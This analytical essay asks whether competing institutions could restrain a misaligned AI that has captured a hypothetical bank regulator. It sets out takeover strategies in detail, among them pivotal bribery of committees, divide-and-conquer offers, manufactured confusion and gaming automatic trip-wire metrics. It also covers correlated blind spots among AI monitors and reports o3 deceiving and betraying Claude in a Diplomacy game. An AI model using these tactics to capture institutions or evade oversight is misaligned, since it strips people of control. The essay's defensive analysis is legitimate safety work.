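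Whether the overseers can use the budget against the regulator depends on what happens when they don't agree on one. In some countries last year's budget continues, so the regulator keeps running. If its funding instead lapses unless all three overseers approve it, any of them can block it, and the lower house could refuse to fund the regulator until it drops the AI system. But the lower house will probably approve the money if it thinks having no bank inspections would be worse than having a regulator at 9.

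Dismissal can be even quicker, since a minister with the power to fire the head of the regulator can do so in a day. But the new head would inherit the same AI and staff, so a power to cancel the contract for the system would be more useful. Any power that one person can use alone is also dangerous if the AI captures that person. For example, a captured president could dismiss the governor of the central bank, who might be the only official still checking the ratings.

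Making an AI's authority easier to withdraw than to grant would partly solve this. Any one of the three overseers could suspend the system, but all three would have to agree to restore it. If human examiners would return the regulator to 5, a single overseer could undo the AI's move to 9. Countries already vary the number of veto players by subject. Tsebelis cites American monetary policy, which Congress delegated to an independent agency so that it wouldn't need the agreement of all three. However, a hostile or captured overseer could suspend a system that works well, and the arrangement requires examiners who can still rate banks without the AI.

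### Can institutions act fast enough?

Overseers with the power to act still need time to use it. An American federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side, but the order normally lapses within 14 days. A full case takes much longer. In October 2020 the Justice Department sued Google over its dominance of internet search. It won in August 2024 and got a ruling on remedies in September 2025.

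Legislatures vary just as widely. During the financial panic of 2008, Congress passed the bank rescue two weeks after the Treasury proposed it. The Dodd-Frank Act, which later reformed American financial regulation, took 13 months from the Treasury's proposal to the president's signature. Agreements between countries are slower. International bank supervisors settled the last part of the Basel III rules on bank capital in December 2017, and the European Union began applying most of it in January 2025.

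AI systems can act much more quickly. The agents that broke into Hugging Face averaged more than 160 logged actions an hour. But an AI's speed matters little when its plans depend on slower processes. A lenient rating helps a bank only as fast as the bank can find borrowers. If the favoured banks grew by 2 percent a month, they would be 29 percent larger after 13 months, and more than three times as large after the nearly five years that the Google case took. The delay in undoing the capture would therefore do damage even though the AI gains nothing from being fast.

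Speed matters more when the AI can adapt to what the overseers do. Suppose they need *D* days to spot and ban a form of favouritism, and the AI needs *A* days to find another. Favouritism then continues for a fraction *D*/(*D* + *A*) of the time. If the overseers take 21 days and the AI takes one, it continues 95 percent of the time. If a human lobbyist needed six months to find each new method, it would continue about 10 percent of the time. Overseers facing an AI would do better to suspend the whole system than to ban its methods one at a time.

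Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, made a broader version of this argument on the 80,000 Hours podcast. Laws, governments and social norms limit how much power anyone can gather, and they developed over centuries to work at human speed and with human abilities. She doubts that they will still work once companies or governments can use vast numbers of AI workers. Change might be too fast for institutions to respond to, or too confusing for people to see what is happening. She is mainly worried about small groups of people using AI to take power, but she thinks the distinction between that and AIs taking power themselves is drawn largely for convenience.

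Much depends on how fast AI changes society. Hadshar says she would expect human institutions to respond in time if change continued at its usual speed, but she doesn't find that speed plausible. Her interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that armed forces adopt technology slowly. Hadshar replied that slow adoption worries her too, because an organisation that moves slowly and then rushes may never have learned to vet new systems. If one supplier were far ahead of the rest, its own AI might also be the only tool good enough to check its products.

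Hadshar's proposals include giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists access to excellent AI, so that the executive branch isn't alone in benefiting from it. This would speed up the reading and analysis that oversight requires. A court with a good AI system could compare ten thousand bank ratings in a day. But this access would not shorten the time that the parties need to prepare a defence, or make the president in the worked example more willing to sign a stricter law.

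She also supports training government AI systems to obey the law, as Cullen O'Keefe and others at the Institute for Law & AI have proposed. This would make it harder for a head of state to use the systems for a coup. It is a weaker defence against a misaligned AI, because its training to obey the law could fail like the rest of its training. The lenient ratings may also be legal.

Institutions can also address the speed problem by deciding in advance how to respond. American stock exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close. The halt is automatic, so it works at the speed of the computers that do the trading. A bank regulator could have a similar rule that automatically suspended its AI whenever its ratings differed too much from those of human examiners on a random sample. Such a rule has to be based on something measurable,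 and the AI would have a reason to keep that measurement just below the limit.

### One night in Seoul

South Korea is an example of how quickly institutions can reverse a seizure of power. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on live television and accused the opposition of paralysing the government. He used soldiers, so this was not a takeover without force, but the other institutions still had to undo what one of them had done.

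| Time in Seoul | What happened |
|---|---|
| 3 December, about 10:30 pm | Yoon declared martial law. |
| 11 pm | A military decree banned political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and put the media under military control. |
| Around midnight | Soldiers arrived at the Assembly by helicopter and broke into the building. Some members climbed the fence to get in, and staff barricaded the doors. |
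| 4 December, about 1 am | All 190 members present, out of 300, voted to demand an end to martial law. |
| About 4:30 am | Yoon announced that he would lift it, and the cabinet approved. |

The Assembly could do this because Article 77 of the constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members demand it. The members needed 151 votes in a single chamber and nobody else's consent. Opposition parties held 192 seats, enough to pass the demand alone, though 18 members of Yoon's own party voted with them.

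The Assembly needed less than three hours to demand an end to martial law, but removing Yoon from office took longer because it required two thirds of the Assembly and then the Constitutional Court. The first attempt, on 7 December, failed when nearly all of his party's members left the chamber before the vote. The second passed on 14 December with 204 votes, four more than necessary, and the court removed him on 4 April 2025. As in the worked example, the number of people who had to agree made a large difference.

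It also helped that Yoon declared martial law publicly, so nobody had to prove what he had done or who was responsible. The decree threatened the Assembly's own members, which gave them a strong reason to resist it. In the hypothetical case, the AI announces nothing, each of its ratings looks defensible, and it might arrange for others to take the blame. No clause in the constitution sets out what parliament should do about a regulator that has slowly become too lenient.

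A legislature could at least copy the clear remedy by passing a law that lets a simple majority of one chamber order any agency to stop using an AI system for 90 days while outsiders examine it. This would avoid a long argument about the legislature's powers, but someone would still have to produce enough evidence to convince a majority.

The Assembly's victory also depended on people who hesitated to carry out orders. Military commanders later testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag members out of the building, but the soldiers did not do it. Hadshar argues on 80,000 Hours that AI could remove this protection, because people who want to seize power would no longer need many others to cooperate. An AI system that had captured a regulator could have its copies do work that the regulator's staff might refuse to do.

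Finally, martial law lasted only about six hours, so there was little to rebuild. When the soldiers left, the Assembly still had its members, staff and records. But if the regulator switched off its AI after five years, it might have too few examiners who could inspect a bank without it, and training new ones would take years. Parliament would also have to decide what to do about favoured banks that had tripled in size, whose customers and employees had done nothing wrong.

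## How could an AI use the rivalry between institutions?

The deadlocks and delays described so far would protect a captured regulator even if the AI did nothing to cause them. The AI could also approach the other institutions one at a time and offer each something that institution would not want a rival to get first.

### Shulman's argument

The researcher Carl Shulman described this strategy in 2023 to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. His scenario starts with AI systems that have hacked the servers they run on, so their developers no longer control them. It continues roughly as follows:

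1. The leading countries distrust each other and race to build better AI. Countries that have fallen behind would give a lot for access to the most advanced systems.
2. The AI offers them technology that would let them catch up. In return it wants server farms under its own control and workers to build robots. Shulman's examples of possible customers are North Korea, China and Russia.
3. These countries have little reason to trust the AI, so it hands over some things whose benefits they can check immediately.
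4. It tells each country that if it refuses, the leading powers will stay ahead, and some other government or organisation may accept the deal.
5. The countries that accept grow stronger, and the AI becomes the centre of a coalition.

Shulman compares the last step with the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which most of the soldiers who overthrew the Aztecs were their local enemies, whom the Spanish later subjugated too. Patel adds the example of the East India Company, which allied with some Indian kingdoms against others.

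Shulman's scenario, as it stands, is not a takeover without force. Besides hacking, the AI can threaten to kill most people with a bioweapon, threaten individual leaders with assassination, and improve its allies' weapons until nobody dares attack them. These threats are why other countries don't bomb the server farms. Without them, the first four steps still work, because they depend only on trade and on fear of being left behind. The fifth step is much weaker, since other countries could cut off the AI's allies from chips and trade, and the AI would have to hold its coalition together with services alone. Shulman doesn't expect persuasion to be enough either, because he says people resist it a good deal and propaganda is one tool among many.

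A version without force could take place inside one country. Suppose the finance ministry and the central bank have competed for years over banking policy, and the regulator's AI privately offers each of them early warnings about failing banks. Each would prefer that neither accept secret help from a system nobody has checked, but neither wants to be the one without the warnings. Their payoffs might look like this, with the finance ministry's first:

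| | Central bank refuses | Central bank accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Finance ministry refuses** | 0, 0 | −10, −2 |
| **Finance ministry accepts** | −2, −10 | −6, −6 |

The finance ministry would refuse if it were sure that the central bank would refuse. But if it thinks the central bank will accept with probability *p*, it loses 2 + 4*p* on average by accepting and 10*p* by refusing, so accepting is better whenever *p* is above one third. The AI can therefore win over both institutions with an offer that each would refuse if it trusted the other to refuse.

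The result changes if the institutions expect dependence on the AI to end badly. If each lost 12 instead of 6 when both accept, the expected loss from accepting would be 2 + 10*p*, which is always worse than refusing. The fate of Spain's allies is a reason to expect the higher loss. An institution that believes the AI will eventually rule everyone gains nothing by joining early, unless early partners get better treatment.

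Patel made a similar objection. He couldn't imagine any government being stupid enough to help an AI build robot armies, though he allowed that an AI might pass itself off as a human group. Shulman replied that one might hope no government would. But the AI could argue that it had never agreed to human rule, that it was not hostile to humanity's survival, and that it could treat its partners well with little sacrifice. It could also point out that others might accept its offer.

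Patel's objection is strong when the AI asks for something as alarming as a robot army. The regulator's AI would ask the finance ministry only for access to some files, and an official could agree without being stupid. But one such exchange gives the AI very little control, so it would need many, and each gives somebody another chance to ask why the regulator is being so helpful.

### Confusion about who is responsible

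Paul Christiano made a related argument in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI follow human intentions, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports him saying that an AI working against a company or a government could recruit human allies and "play off humans with conflicting goals". If the government then took dramatic steps to shut the AI down, the AI could create confusion about what was happening. An ordinary person would not know whether the AI was causing the trouble or whether the government or the technology companies were abusing AI.

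Shulman's AI divides institutions by giving them different interests, whereas Christiano's could also divide institutions that share an interest, by making them disagree about the facts. Suppose the finance minister orders the regulator to suspend its AI. The favoured banks say that she wants to control bank supervision before an election. The head of the regulator, who doesn't realise that the AI is now in control, sincerely agrees with them. With very little effort from the AI, a judge who has seen ministers try this before now has good reason to hesitate before upholding the order.

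This complicates the argument that rivalry protects against takeover, because suspicion of people who claim emergency powers is one of the most useful habits of a pluralist society. It helped South Korea's National Assembly reject martial law within hours. But the same suspicion would fall on an honest government trying to switch off an AI that had done nothing obviously violent. Identifying the culprit can also take time, even when nobody is trying to hide who is responsible. Hugging Face took about a week to learn that OpenAI's agents had broken into its systems.

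Confusion could also hurt the AI. Officials who can't tell what a system is doing may turn it off, and a bank that doesn't know whom it is dealing with may refuse to go ahead. Christiano's point is most worrying where the AI benefits from delay, as the regulator's system does.

Christiano's wider case includes force. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he lists hacking, drones and new weapons among the advantages he thinks AI systems would have over people, along with politics and persuasion. He puts the chance of a takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can, though he says any such number is subjective. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026), he said the risk over the next year looked more like 10 percent than 1 percent. Neither figure is an estimate of how likely an AI would be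 to succeed through political rivalry alone.

An AI might also stop long before it needed allies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who shares much of Christiano's worry, lists several ways in which an AI that had seized control of its own test could be less dangerous than feared in his newsletter thezvi (2026). For example, it might collect its reward and not care about controlling anything else.

### Why a shared interest may not be enough

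Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2009), in *Divide and Conquer*, call the maxim a placeholder for a family of related ideas. They sort its mechanisms using games in which cooperation would be best for everyone but each player is tempted away from it by safety or a quick gain. The strategies that matter most here work even on people who all want the same thing.

The most striking example is a scheme for bribing a committee, from Dal Bó's *Bribing Voters* (2007). The 2004 version introduces it with three neighbours who jointly own a green space and a developer who wants to build on it. All three would hate the result, and two votes are enough to approve the sale. The developer promises each neighbour a penny for voting yes, plus full compensation for the loss if that neighbour's vote decides the outcome.

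The same scheme works on a larger committee. Suppose that five members of a parliamentary committee are voting on whether to let the regulator's AI inspect banks with no human examiner. Each member would lose 10 if the motion passed, and three votes carry it. The AI promises each member 11 for a yes vote that proves pivotal and 1 for any other yes vote. One member's payoffs are then:

| Other members voting yes | If she votes yes | If she votes no |
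|---|---|---|
| None or one | 1 | 0 |
| Two | 11 − 10 = 1 | 0 |
| Three or four | 1 − 10 = −9 | −10 |

Each of the five members is better off by 1 if she votes yes, whatever the others do, so all five vote yes and the motion passes. The motion would have passed even if one of them had voted no, so no vote was pivotal. The AI therefore pays each member 1, or 5 in total, and the members together lose 50.

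Bribing a single decision-maker would have cost the AI more than 10, so in this case five people are cheaper to bribe than one. The AI could also pay each member a penny instead of 1, which is why Dal Bó concludes that an outsider can capture a committee at virtually no cost. His result holds for a committee of any size and any voting rule short of unanimity. If all five had to agree, every yes vote would be pivotal and the AI would owe 55, just as the politician in Besley and Prat's model had to pay every newspaper in full.

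Dal Bó suggests that cheap capture of this kind could help explain why political favours seem to cost so little. He cites American data in which certain interest groups received benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent on influence. This doesn't show that pivotal bribes are common, since politicians may have supported many of those policies anyway.

For the scheme to work, the briber must explain an unusual offer to every member, see how each one voted, and persuade them that she'll pay. Dal Bó notes that complicated offers may be hard to communicate quickly and safely. If she can promise only a fixed sum for each yes vote, or a fixed sum if the motion passes, she must fully compensate three of the five members, which costs 30. An AI that can talk to each member separately and tailor each offer would find the complicated scheme easier to carry out than a human briber would.

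A briber can also succeed by making people think that others have already accepted. *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* discusses the union leader Jimmy Hoffa, whose associates tried to bribe jurors at his trial in the 1960s. The testimony against him suggests that he tried to convince jurors he had already bought the others. The more votes a briber has bought, the less likely any one vote is to matter, so each remaining voter will accept a smaller sum. An AI that negotiates with every institution in private could claim to each that it has the others' support, and the institutions would have no easy way to check.

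### Keeping a rival out

Economists have studied the same weakness in markets. In what they call naked exclusion, an established seller gets buyers to sign contracts not to buy from anyone else, purely to keep a competitor out. The competitor can cover its costs only if enough buyers are still free to buy from it. Landeo and Spier (2009) tested this strategy experimentally in *Naked Exclusion*, using the setting that Rasmusen, Ramseyer and Wiley (1991) and Segal and Whinston (2000) described.

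Suppose three ministries use the regulator's AI, and a new company has built a trustworthy alternative but needs at least two ministries as customers. Each ministry would gain 9 by switching. Keeping the company out is worth 7 per ministry to the developer of the existing AI, or 21 in total, which is less than the 27 the ministries would lose.

If the developer must offer everyone the same terms, it can pay each ministry at most 7 to sign an exclusive contract. The ministries do best if they all refuse. But a ministry that expects the other two to sign may as well take the money, because the new company won't come anyway. Economists call this kind of game a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each leave to catch a hare alone.

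If the developer can treat the ministries differently, it no longer depends on their mistrust of each other. It can pay two of them slightly more than 9 each, about 18 in total, and offer the third nothing. Those two gain slightly by signing, whatever the others do, so the new company stays away and the third ministry bears the loss.

The developer pays even less if it approaches the ministries one at a time. Suppose the first ministry refuses an offer of 1. The developer can then buy the other two for about 18 and still come out ahead. The first ministry would lose the alternative anyway, so it signs for 1. The second ministry knows that if it refuses, the developer will pay the third slightly more than 9, so it also signs for 1. The developer has kept its competitor out for 2, while the ministries lose 27. As with pivotal bribes, the developer never has to make the large payments. This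 is Shulman's fourth step in its purest form, since each ministry accepts only because it believes another will.

People behaved partly the same way in the laboratory. Landeo and Spier found that when the seller had to offer everyone the same terms, letting the buyers talk to each other made exclusion less likely and the seller's offers more generous. When buyers could talk but the seller could offer them different terms, exclusion was more likely than under equal terms, and sellers turned to divide-and-conquer offers. According to the working paper, exclusion was also much more common when the seller chose the buyers' payoffs than when the experimenters fixed them. An AI that designs its own offers would be in the seller's position.

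Secret offers reduced the seller's power to exclude rivals profitably. One likely reason is that a buyer who can't see the other contracts can't be sure that the other buyers have accepted. Secrecy would therefore help a pivotal briber, whose offers work whatever the others do, but it could weaken an AI whose offers depend on institutions seeing that resistance would fail.

The same thing can happen to people who share the cost of fighting back. *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement* (Che and Spier, 2008) models one defendant facing several plaintiffs, where suing has a fixed cost. Suppose that three banks each have a claim of 10 against the regulator and that a lawsuit costs 12 however many of them join. Together their claims are worth 18 after costs, or 6 each. The regulator offers the first bank slightly more than 6, and the bank accepts because it would get only 6 by suing. The second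 bank would then have to share the costs with only the third, so it accepts slightly more than 4. The third would lose money by suing alone and gets nothing. Together the banks get about 10 instead of 18. Che and Spier find that the problem is worse when there are more plaintiffs and when the offers are made in sequence, and that transfers among the plaintiffs help.

### What defeats these offers

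Talking helps when institutions want to refuse and only need to know that the others will too. In the stag hunt, one reliable phone call between two ministries would be enough. Talking doesn't help against pivotal bribes because, as Dal Bó points out, voting yes is each member's best choice whatever the others do. The members could all promise to vote no, and each would still gain by breaking the promise. The students in Cason and Mui's experiments did better than this kind of theory predicts, because some were willing to lose money to resist an abuse. Officials might be willing too, particularly if the motion were clearly dangerous.

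Talking to the competitor that the offers are meant to keep out can also help. In a follow-up experiment, Landeo and Spier (2012, *Exclusive Dealing and Market Foreclosure*) found that buyers coordinated better on letting the new seller in when they could communicate with it. The company with the trustworthy AI has a strong reason to tell each ministry what the others have decided.

Binding commitments are a stronger defence, as long as the members make them before the offers arrive. Suppose the five committee members sign an enforceable agreement that anyone who votes yes owes the others 20. The AI could then no longer win votes by promising 1 for a vote that isn't pivotal, and would have to pay each member more than 20. Dal Bó thinks political parties may partly serve this purpose, because a party can punish members who break an agreement. But a party that had accepted the AI's help could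 use the same punishments to make its members vote as the AI wants.

He also examines a rule that lets members switch to unanimity after they have heard the offers. If all members must agree to switch, the AI has to fully compensate only one, at a cost of 10. If any member can demand the switch, nobody can push through a motion that harms the members more than it benefits the briber. But unanimity, like veto players, would also protect the AI's powers from a later motion to withdraw them.

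Members are also harder to bribe if voting yes hurts them personally, whether or not the motion passes. A legislator whose voters can see her record may lose her seat over one bad vote. If a yes vote does harm worth *c* to each of the five members, the lowest price for buying the committee is about 5*c* or 3(10 + *c*), whichever is less. That is 20 at *c* = 4 and 40 at *c* = 8.

Secret votes remove this pressure, but they stop the briber from seeing who voted which way. If she can see only whether the motion passed, she has to pay 30. With these numbers, the committee should vote publicly if *c* is above 6 and secretly if it is below. Dal Bó uses this trade-off to explain why general elections have secret ballots while legislatures often vote in public. For decisions about AI, public votes would help only if voters understood the issue well enough to punish a bad vote.

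An equal-treatment rule would also help in the case of the ministries. If an AI developer had to offer every agency the same contract, it could no longer win over two of them and ignore the third. Governments could write such a rule into their purchasing laws. The rule would help less with a service that keeps its value when every ministry has it.

Distrust of whoever makes the offer seems the most natural defence against an AI, but the AI could overcome partial distrust by promising more. Dal Bó assumes that members believe the briber's promises, because someone who deals with many committees over time wants a reputation for paying. If members thought the AI would pay only half the time, its promise of 11 for a pivotal vote would be worth 5.5 to them, less than the loss of 10. A promise of 21 would be worth 10.5, and it would cost the AI nothing extra, because the payment never comes due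 if the scheme succeeds. Members would therefore never find out whether the AI would have kept its word.

An AI could still struggle to make large promises believable. Developers replace their models often, and nobody could make a later model keep an earlier one's promises. The AI also cannot legally sign a contract and usually has no money of its own. It would be more convincing if it paid small amounts in advance, as in Shulman's third step, or if a bank or ministry made the promise on its behalf.

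Competition among bribers can also make a committee harder to capture. Dal Bó finds that one party can no longer buy a committee for almost nothing once a second party makes offers. But if entering the contest costs the second party even a small amount, it may stay out, and costless capture can return. The banks that lose from lenient ratings could lobby the committee against the AI, though they would first have to learn about the vote and pay for lobbyists.

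### How Qin divided six states

These models leave out much of what happens between real governments, including old grudges, bad information and leaders who die or change their minds. The conquest of China by the state of Qin shows how the same methods worked over several decades. The political scientist Victoria Hui argues in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005) that Qin succeeded by combining reforms at home with divide-and-conquer diplomacy, bribery and deception abroad.

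Qin's six rivals could ally with one another against Qin, which Chinese writers of the time called a "vertical" alliance, or each could ally with Qin, which they called a "horizontal" one. Qin worked to replace the vertical alliance with horizontal ones. Most of the details come from the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century after the conquest and may have repeated embellished stories.

In his account, the Qin minister Zhang Yi visited the king of Chu in 313 BC and offered him 600 *li* of land, a large territory, if he ended his alliance with the state of Qi. The king ended it, and Zhang Yi then claimed that he had offered only six *li*. Chu attacked Qin in anger, without its former ally, and lost badly.

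Qin later adopted a policy of befriending distant states while attacking its neighbours. Qi, the farthest away, had the least to fear in the short run. After Qin trapped Zhao's army in 260 BC, Zhao asked Qi for grain. An adviser warned the king of Qi that Qi would be in danger if Zhao fell, but the king refused. Zhao's army starved and surrendered. In Qi's last decades, its chief minister took gold from Qin and advised against helping the other states. When Qin attacked Qi in 221 BC, Qi surrendered almost without a fight.

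The rivals did sometimes unite. In 247 BC a coalition led by Lord Xinling, a prince of Wei, defeated Qin's army. Qin then paid people in Wei to spread a rumour that Xinling wanted the throne, and the king took away his command. Xinling's popularity and his victory made the rumour believable. In Christiano's scenario too, a false accusation works best against someone powerful enough that it could be true.

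The case suggests that distrust may not prevent separate deals. Every ruler could learn that Qin had cheated Chu, yet states kept making separate deals with Qin for another ninety years. They did so because they feared Qin or wanted something from it, whether or not they believed its promises.

Qin's diplomacy kept the other states from helping one another, but Qin still needed its armies, which were among the strongest in China, to beat them one at a time. An AI without weapons would have to finish capturing each institution by other means. Qin is better evidence that a patient outsider can keep rivals apart than that it can rule them afterwards.

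### Language models and the game of Diplomacy

Researchers have tested whether AI systems can divide rivals in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players command the great powers of Europe before the First World War. The game uses no dice, and a player who fights alone rarely gets far. Players negotiate in private, then reveal their moves at the same time, and they can break their promises.

Meta's Cicero, presented in 2022, combined a language model with a system for planning moves. It played 40 games of Diplomacy in an anonymous online league, scored more than twice the human average, and finished in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan et al., 2024), a later study of its games against people, concluded that it won mainly through better moves, while people remained better at persuading and deceiving.

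Cicero had been built to play Diplomacy. In 2025 Alex Duffy of the media company Every ran a Diplomacy contest among general-purpose language models with no special training for the game. OpenAI's o3 was the most successful, which Duffy attributed mainly to its skill at deceiving opponents. In one game, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was close to winning with the support of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The o3 model drew Claude into a coalition against Gemini by promising a four-way draw, which the contest's rules did not allow. It then betrayed Claude, eliminated it and won.

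This is a small-scale version of the strategy Shulman described. o3 found the ally its strongest opponent depended on, made that ally an attractive offer and later turned on it. o3 had no technological advantage over the other players, and newer models are much more capable.

Diplomacy rewards this behaviour, though, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model would try it elsewhere. Players expect lies, only one can win, and betrayed players have no court to go to. In real politics, a finance ministry that discovers it has been cheated can publish the correspondence, dismiss those responsible and refuse further dealings. The game also starts every player with roughly equal strength and shows everyone the whole board, so nobody can hide the capture of a province. A skilled player could do worse against institutions that keep records, or better against institutions that don't know they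 are being manipulated.

The victim in Duffy's example was another AI, which suggests that people could use the same strategy against AI systems. Shulman notes that misaligned systems might compete over when to attempt a takeover, because some would expect newer models to replace them if they waited. A government might offer one of them a better deal for exposing the others, but it would have to convince that AI that the government would keep its promise.

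## Do institutions still check one another when all of them rely on AI?

In the scenario so far, the institutions around the hypothetical regulator do most of their own work. Suppose instead that the central bank, the finance ministry, the courts and the largest newspapers also use AI to read files, draft decisions and look for faults in other bodies' work, and that no misaligned AI has captured any of these institutions. They could still fail to check the regulator, either because their AI systems all overlook the same things or because the people who used to do the checking have left.

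### When safeguards share a weakness

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several safeguards fail together because they share a weakness. In 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan and knocked out almost all of its dozen or so backup generators. Having that many gave the plant little more protection against a flood than having one.

Suppose that five institutions each have an AI system that would miss the regulator's favouritism 30 percent of the time. If their misses are independent, all five miss it 0.24 percent of the time (0.3 to the fifth power). Now suppose that a fifth of each system's misses come from a cause that affects all of them, such as a gap in their training text. That cause makes all five fail together 6 percent of the time. The rest of the time, each has about a 26 percent chance of missing the favouritism for its own reasons, but all five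 rarely do so together. The total chance that all five miss it is about 6.1 percent, or 25 times as high as before.

| Number of checkers | All miss it, if their misses are independent | All miss it, if a fifth of each one's misses are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 6.1% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 6.0% |

In the last column, adding checkers soon stops helping because they all miss the same 6 percent of problems. Replacing one of them with a different kind of checker helps much more. Suppose a human examiner who works from the original documents replaces one of the five systems, and her misses are independent of theirs. If she also misses 30 percent of problems, the chance that all five miss a problem drops from 6.1 to 1.9 percent. Even if she misses 60 percent, it drops to 3.8 percent. An institution that keeps people who can work without AI therefore protects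 the others, even if those people are worse at the job than the AI system that could replace them.

This calculation assumes that misses happen by chance. But the regulator's AI could deliberately look for favours that other systems overlook. If those systems run on the same model, it could test each idea on itself first. The shared weakness would then decide the outcome nearly every time, rather than 6 percent of the time.

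### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Institutions could try to avoid this problem by buying their systems from different companies. That would help less if different models tended to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested for this using multiple-choice questions, with 71 models on 14,042 questions from Helm, a leaderboard at Stanford University, and 349 models on 12,032 questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a Helm question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, they picked the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance.

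Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the two have no publicly known connection. If the trend continues, institutions that keep upgrading to the best systems will become less independent of one another.

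*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), an earlier study, tested 37 models on more than 12,000 problems and found 160 that every model got wrong. On seven of those, at least 36 of the models chose the same wrong answer. Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key.

Kim and colleagues also simulated how shared errors affect people who need a second opinion. In the simulation, up to 20 firms rank the same applicants for the same job, and each interviews the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about one applicant in 300 would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about one in five got none. Part of that gap is harmless, because some applicants were unsuitable. But a bank employee with a complaint about the regulator could face the same problem, because if one institution's AI dismissed the complaint, the other institutions' systems would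 tend to dismiss it too.

An AI that inspects another AI may also be too lenient with systems like itself. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge whether 39 models had answered questions correctly, without showing the judges the right answers. One judge, from the Qwen family, rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a Llama model 67 percent, but on a multiple-choice version of the test the Llama model scored 51 percent and the Qwen model 41 percent. All nine judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. If the central bank's AI resembles the regulator's, it may approve the regulator's reports partly because of the resemblance.

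Polling several models doesn't reliably solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3 percent of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a user could not have known which one. When models failed, they picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average.

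Copies of a single model add even less. *N* forecasters whose errors have an average correlation of ρ are worth *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), the errors of copies of the same model correlated at 0.68, so ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand would be worth less than 1.5. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, from three rival companies, on 568 forecasting questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, which would make the three worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an event that nobody could have foreseen makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

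### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Researchers disagree about whether such figures prove that models share flaws. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, point out that two models will agree more than their accuracy predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones, even if they have nothing else in common. When they reanalysed the data from Helm and Hugging Face and let difficulty vary by question, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

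But Jo and colleagues could estimate a question's difficulty only from how the models had answered it. When they analysed OpenAI's models alone, the excess agreement vanished, because any question that all of those models missed counted as hard. The excess agreement came back as they added other companies' models. Models that share a flaw can therefore look independent when they are compared only with each other. Jo and colleagues conclude that they cannot tell which explanation is right for Helm.

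The institutions would be exposed whether the systems share a flaw or some favours are simply hard to detect. Suppose that one in five of the regulator's favours is hard to detect, and that each system misses 90 percent of the hard ones and 15 percent of the others, which again makes 30 percent overall. If their misses are otherwise independent, about 12 percent of the favours would get past all five systems, even though they share no flaw. The explanation matters more for the remedy, because a human examiner adds a great deal if the hard cases are hard only for AI, but little if they are hard for everybody.

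If the models do share flaws, buyers could look for systems that really differ. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They measured how much two models' answers had in common by compressing them together, since texts that share patterns can be compressed further. They compared the results with the models' mistakes on ten separate tests, using a scale on which 0 means that two models agree on wrong answers no more than chance would predict. Pairs with the most similar patterns scored 0.167 and pairs with the least similar scored 0.086. Differences in the meaning of the answers had almost no effect on the score.

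A government could use a test like this to choose suppliers, but even the least similar pairs agreed more often than chance would predict. None of these studies tested whether AI systems can notice that an institution has been captured. Exam questions also have known answers, so developers can find and fix mistakes on them much more easily than they could find a bias in bank inspections.

### Institutions that no longer need people

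Relying on AI could also change whose interests an institution has to serve. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of society without any AI plotting to take it. Kulveit and colleagues think the economy, the state and culture serve people fairly well today partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but more because all three have needed human work to function.

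Firms depend on people as workers and customers. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which has given rulers reasons to educate and listen to their citizens. Even a dictator needs police officers willing to follow orders. Culture depends on people more loosely, because an ideology that ruins the communities that hold it tends to die out with them.

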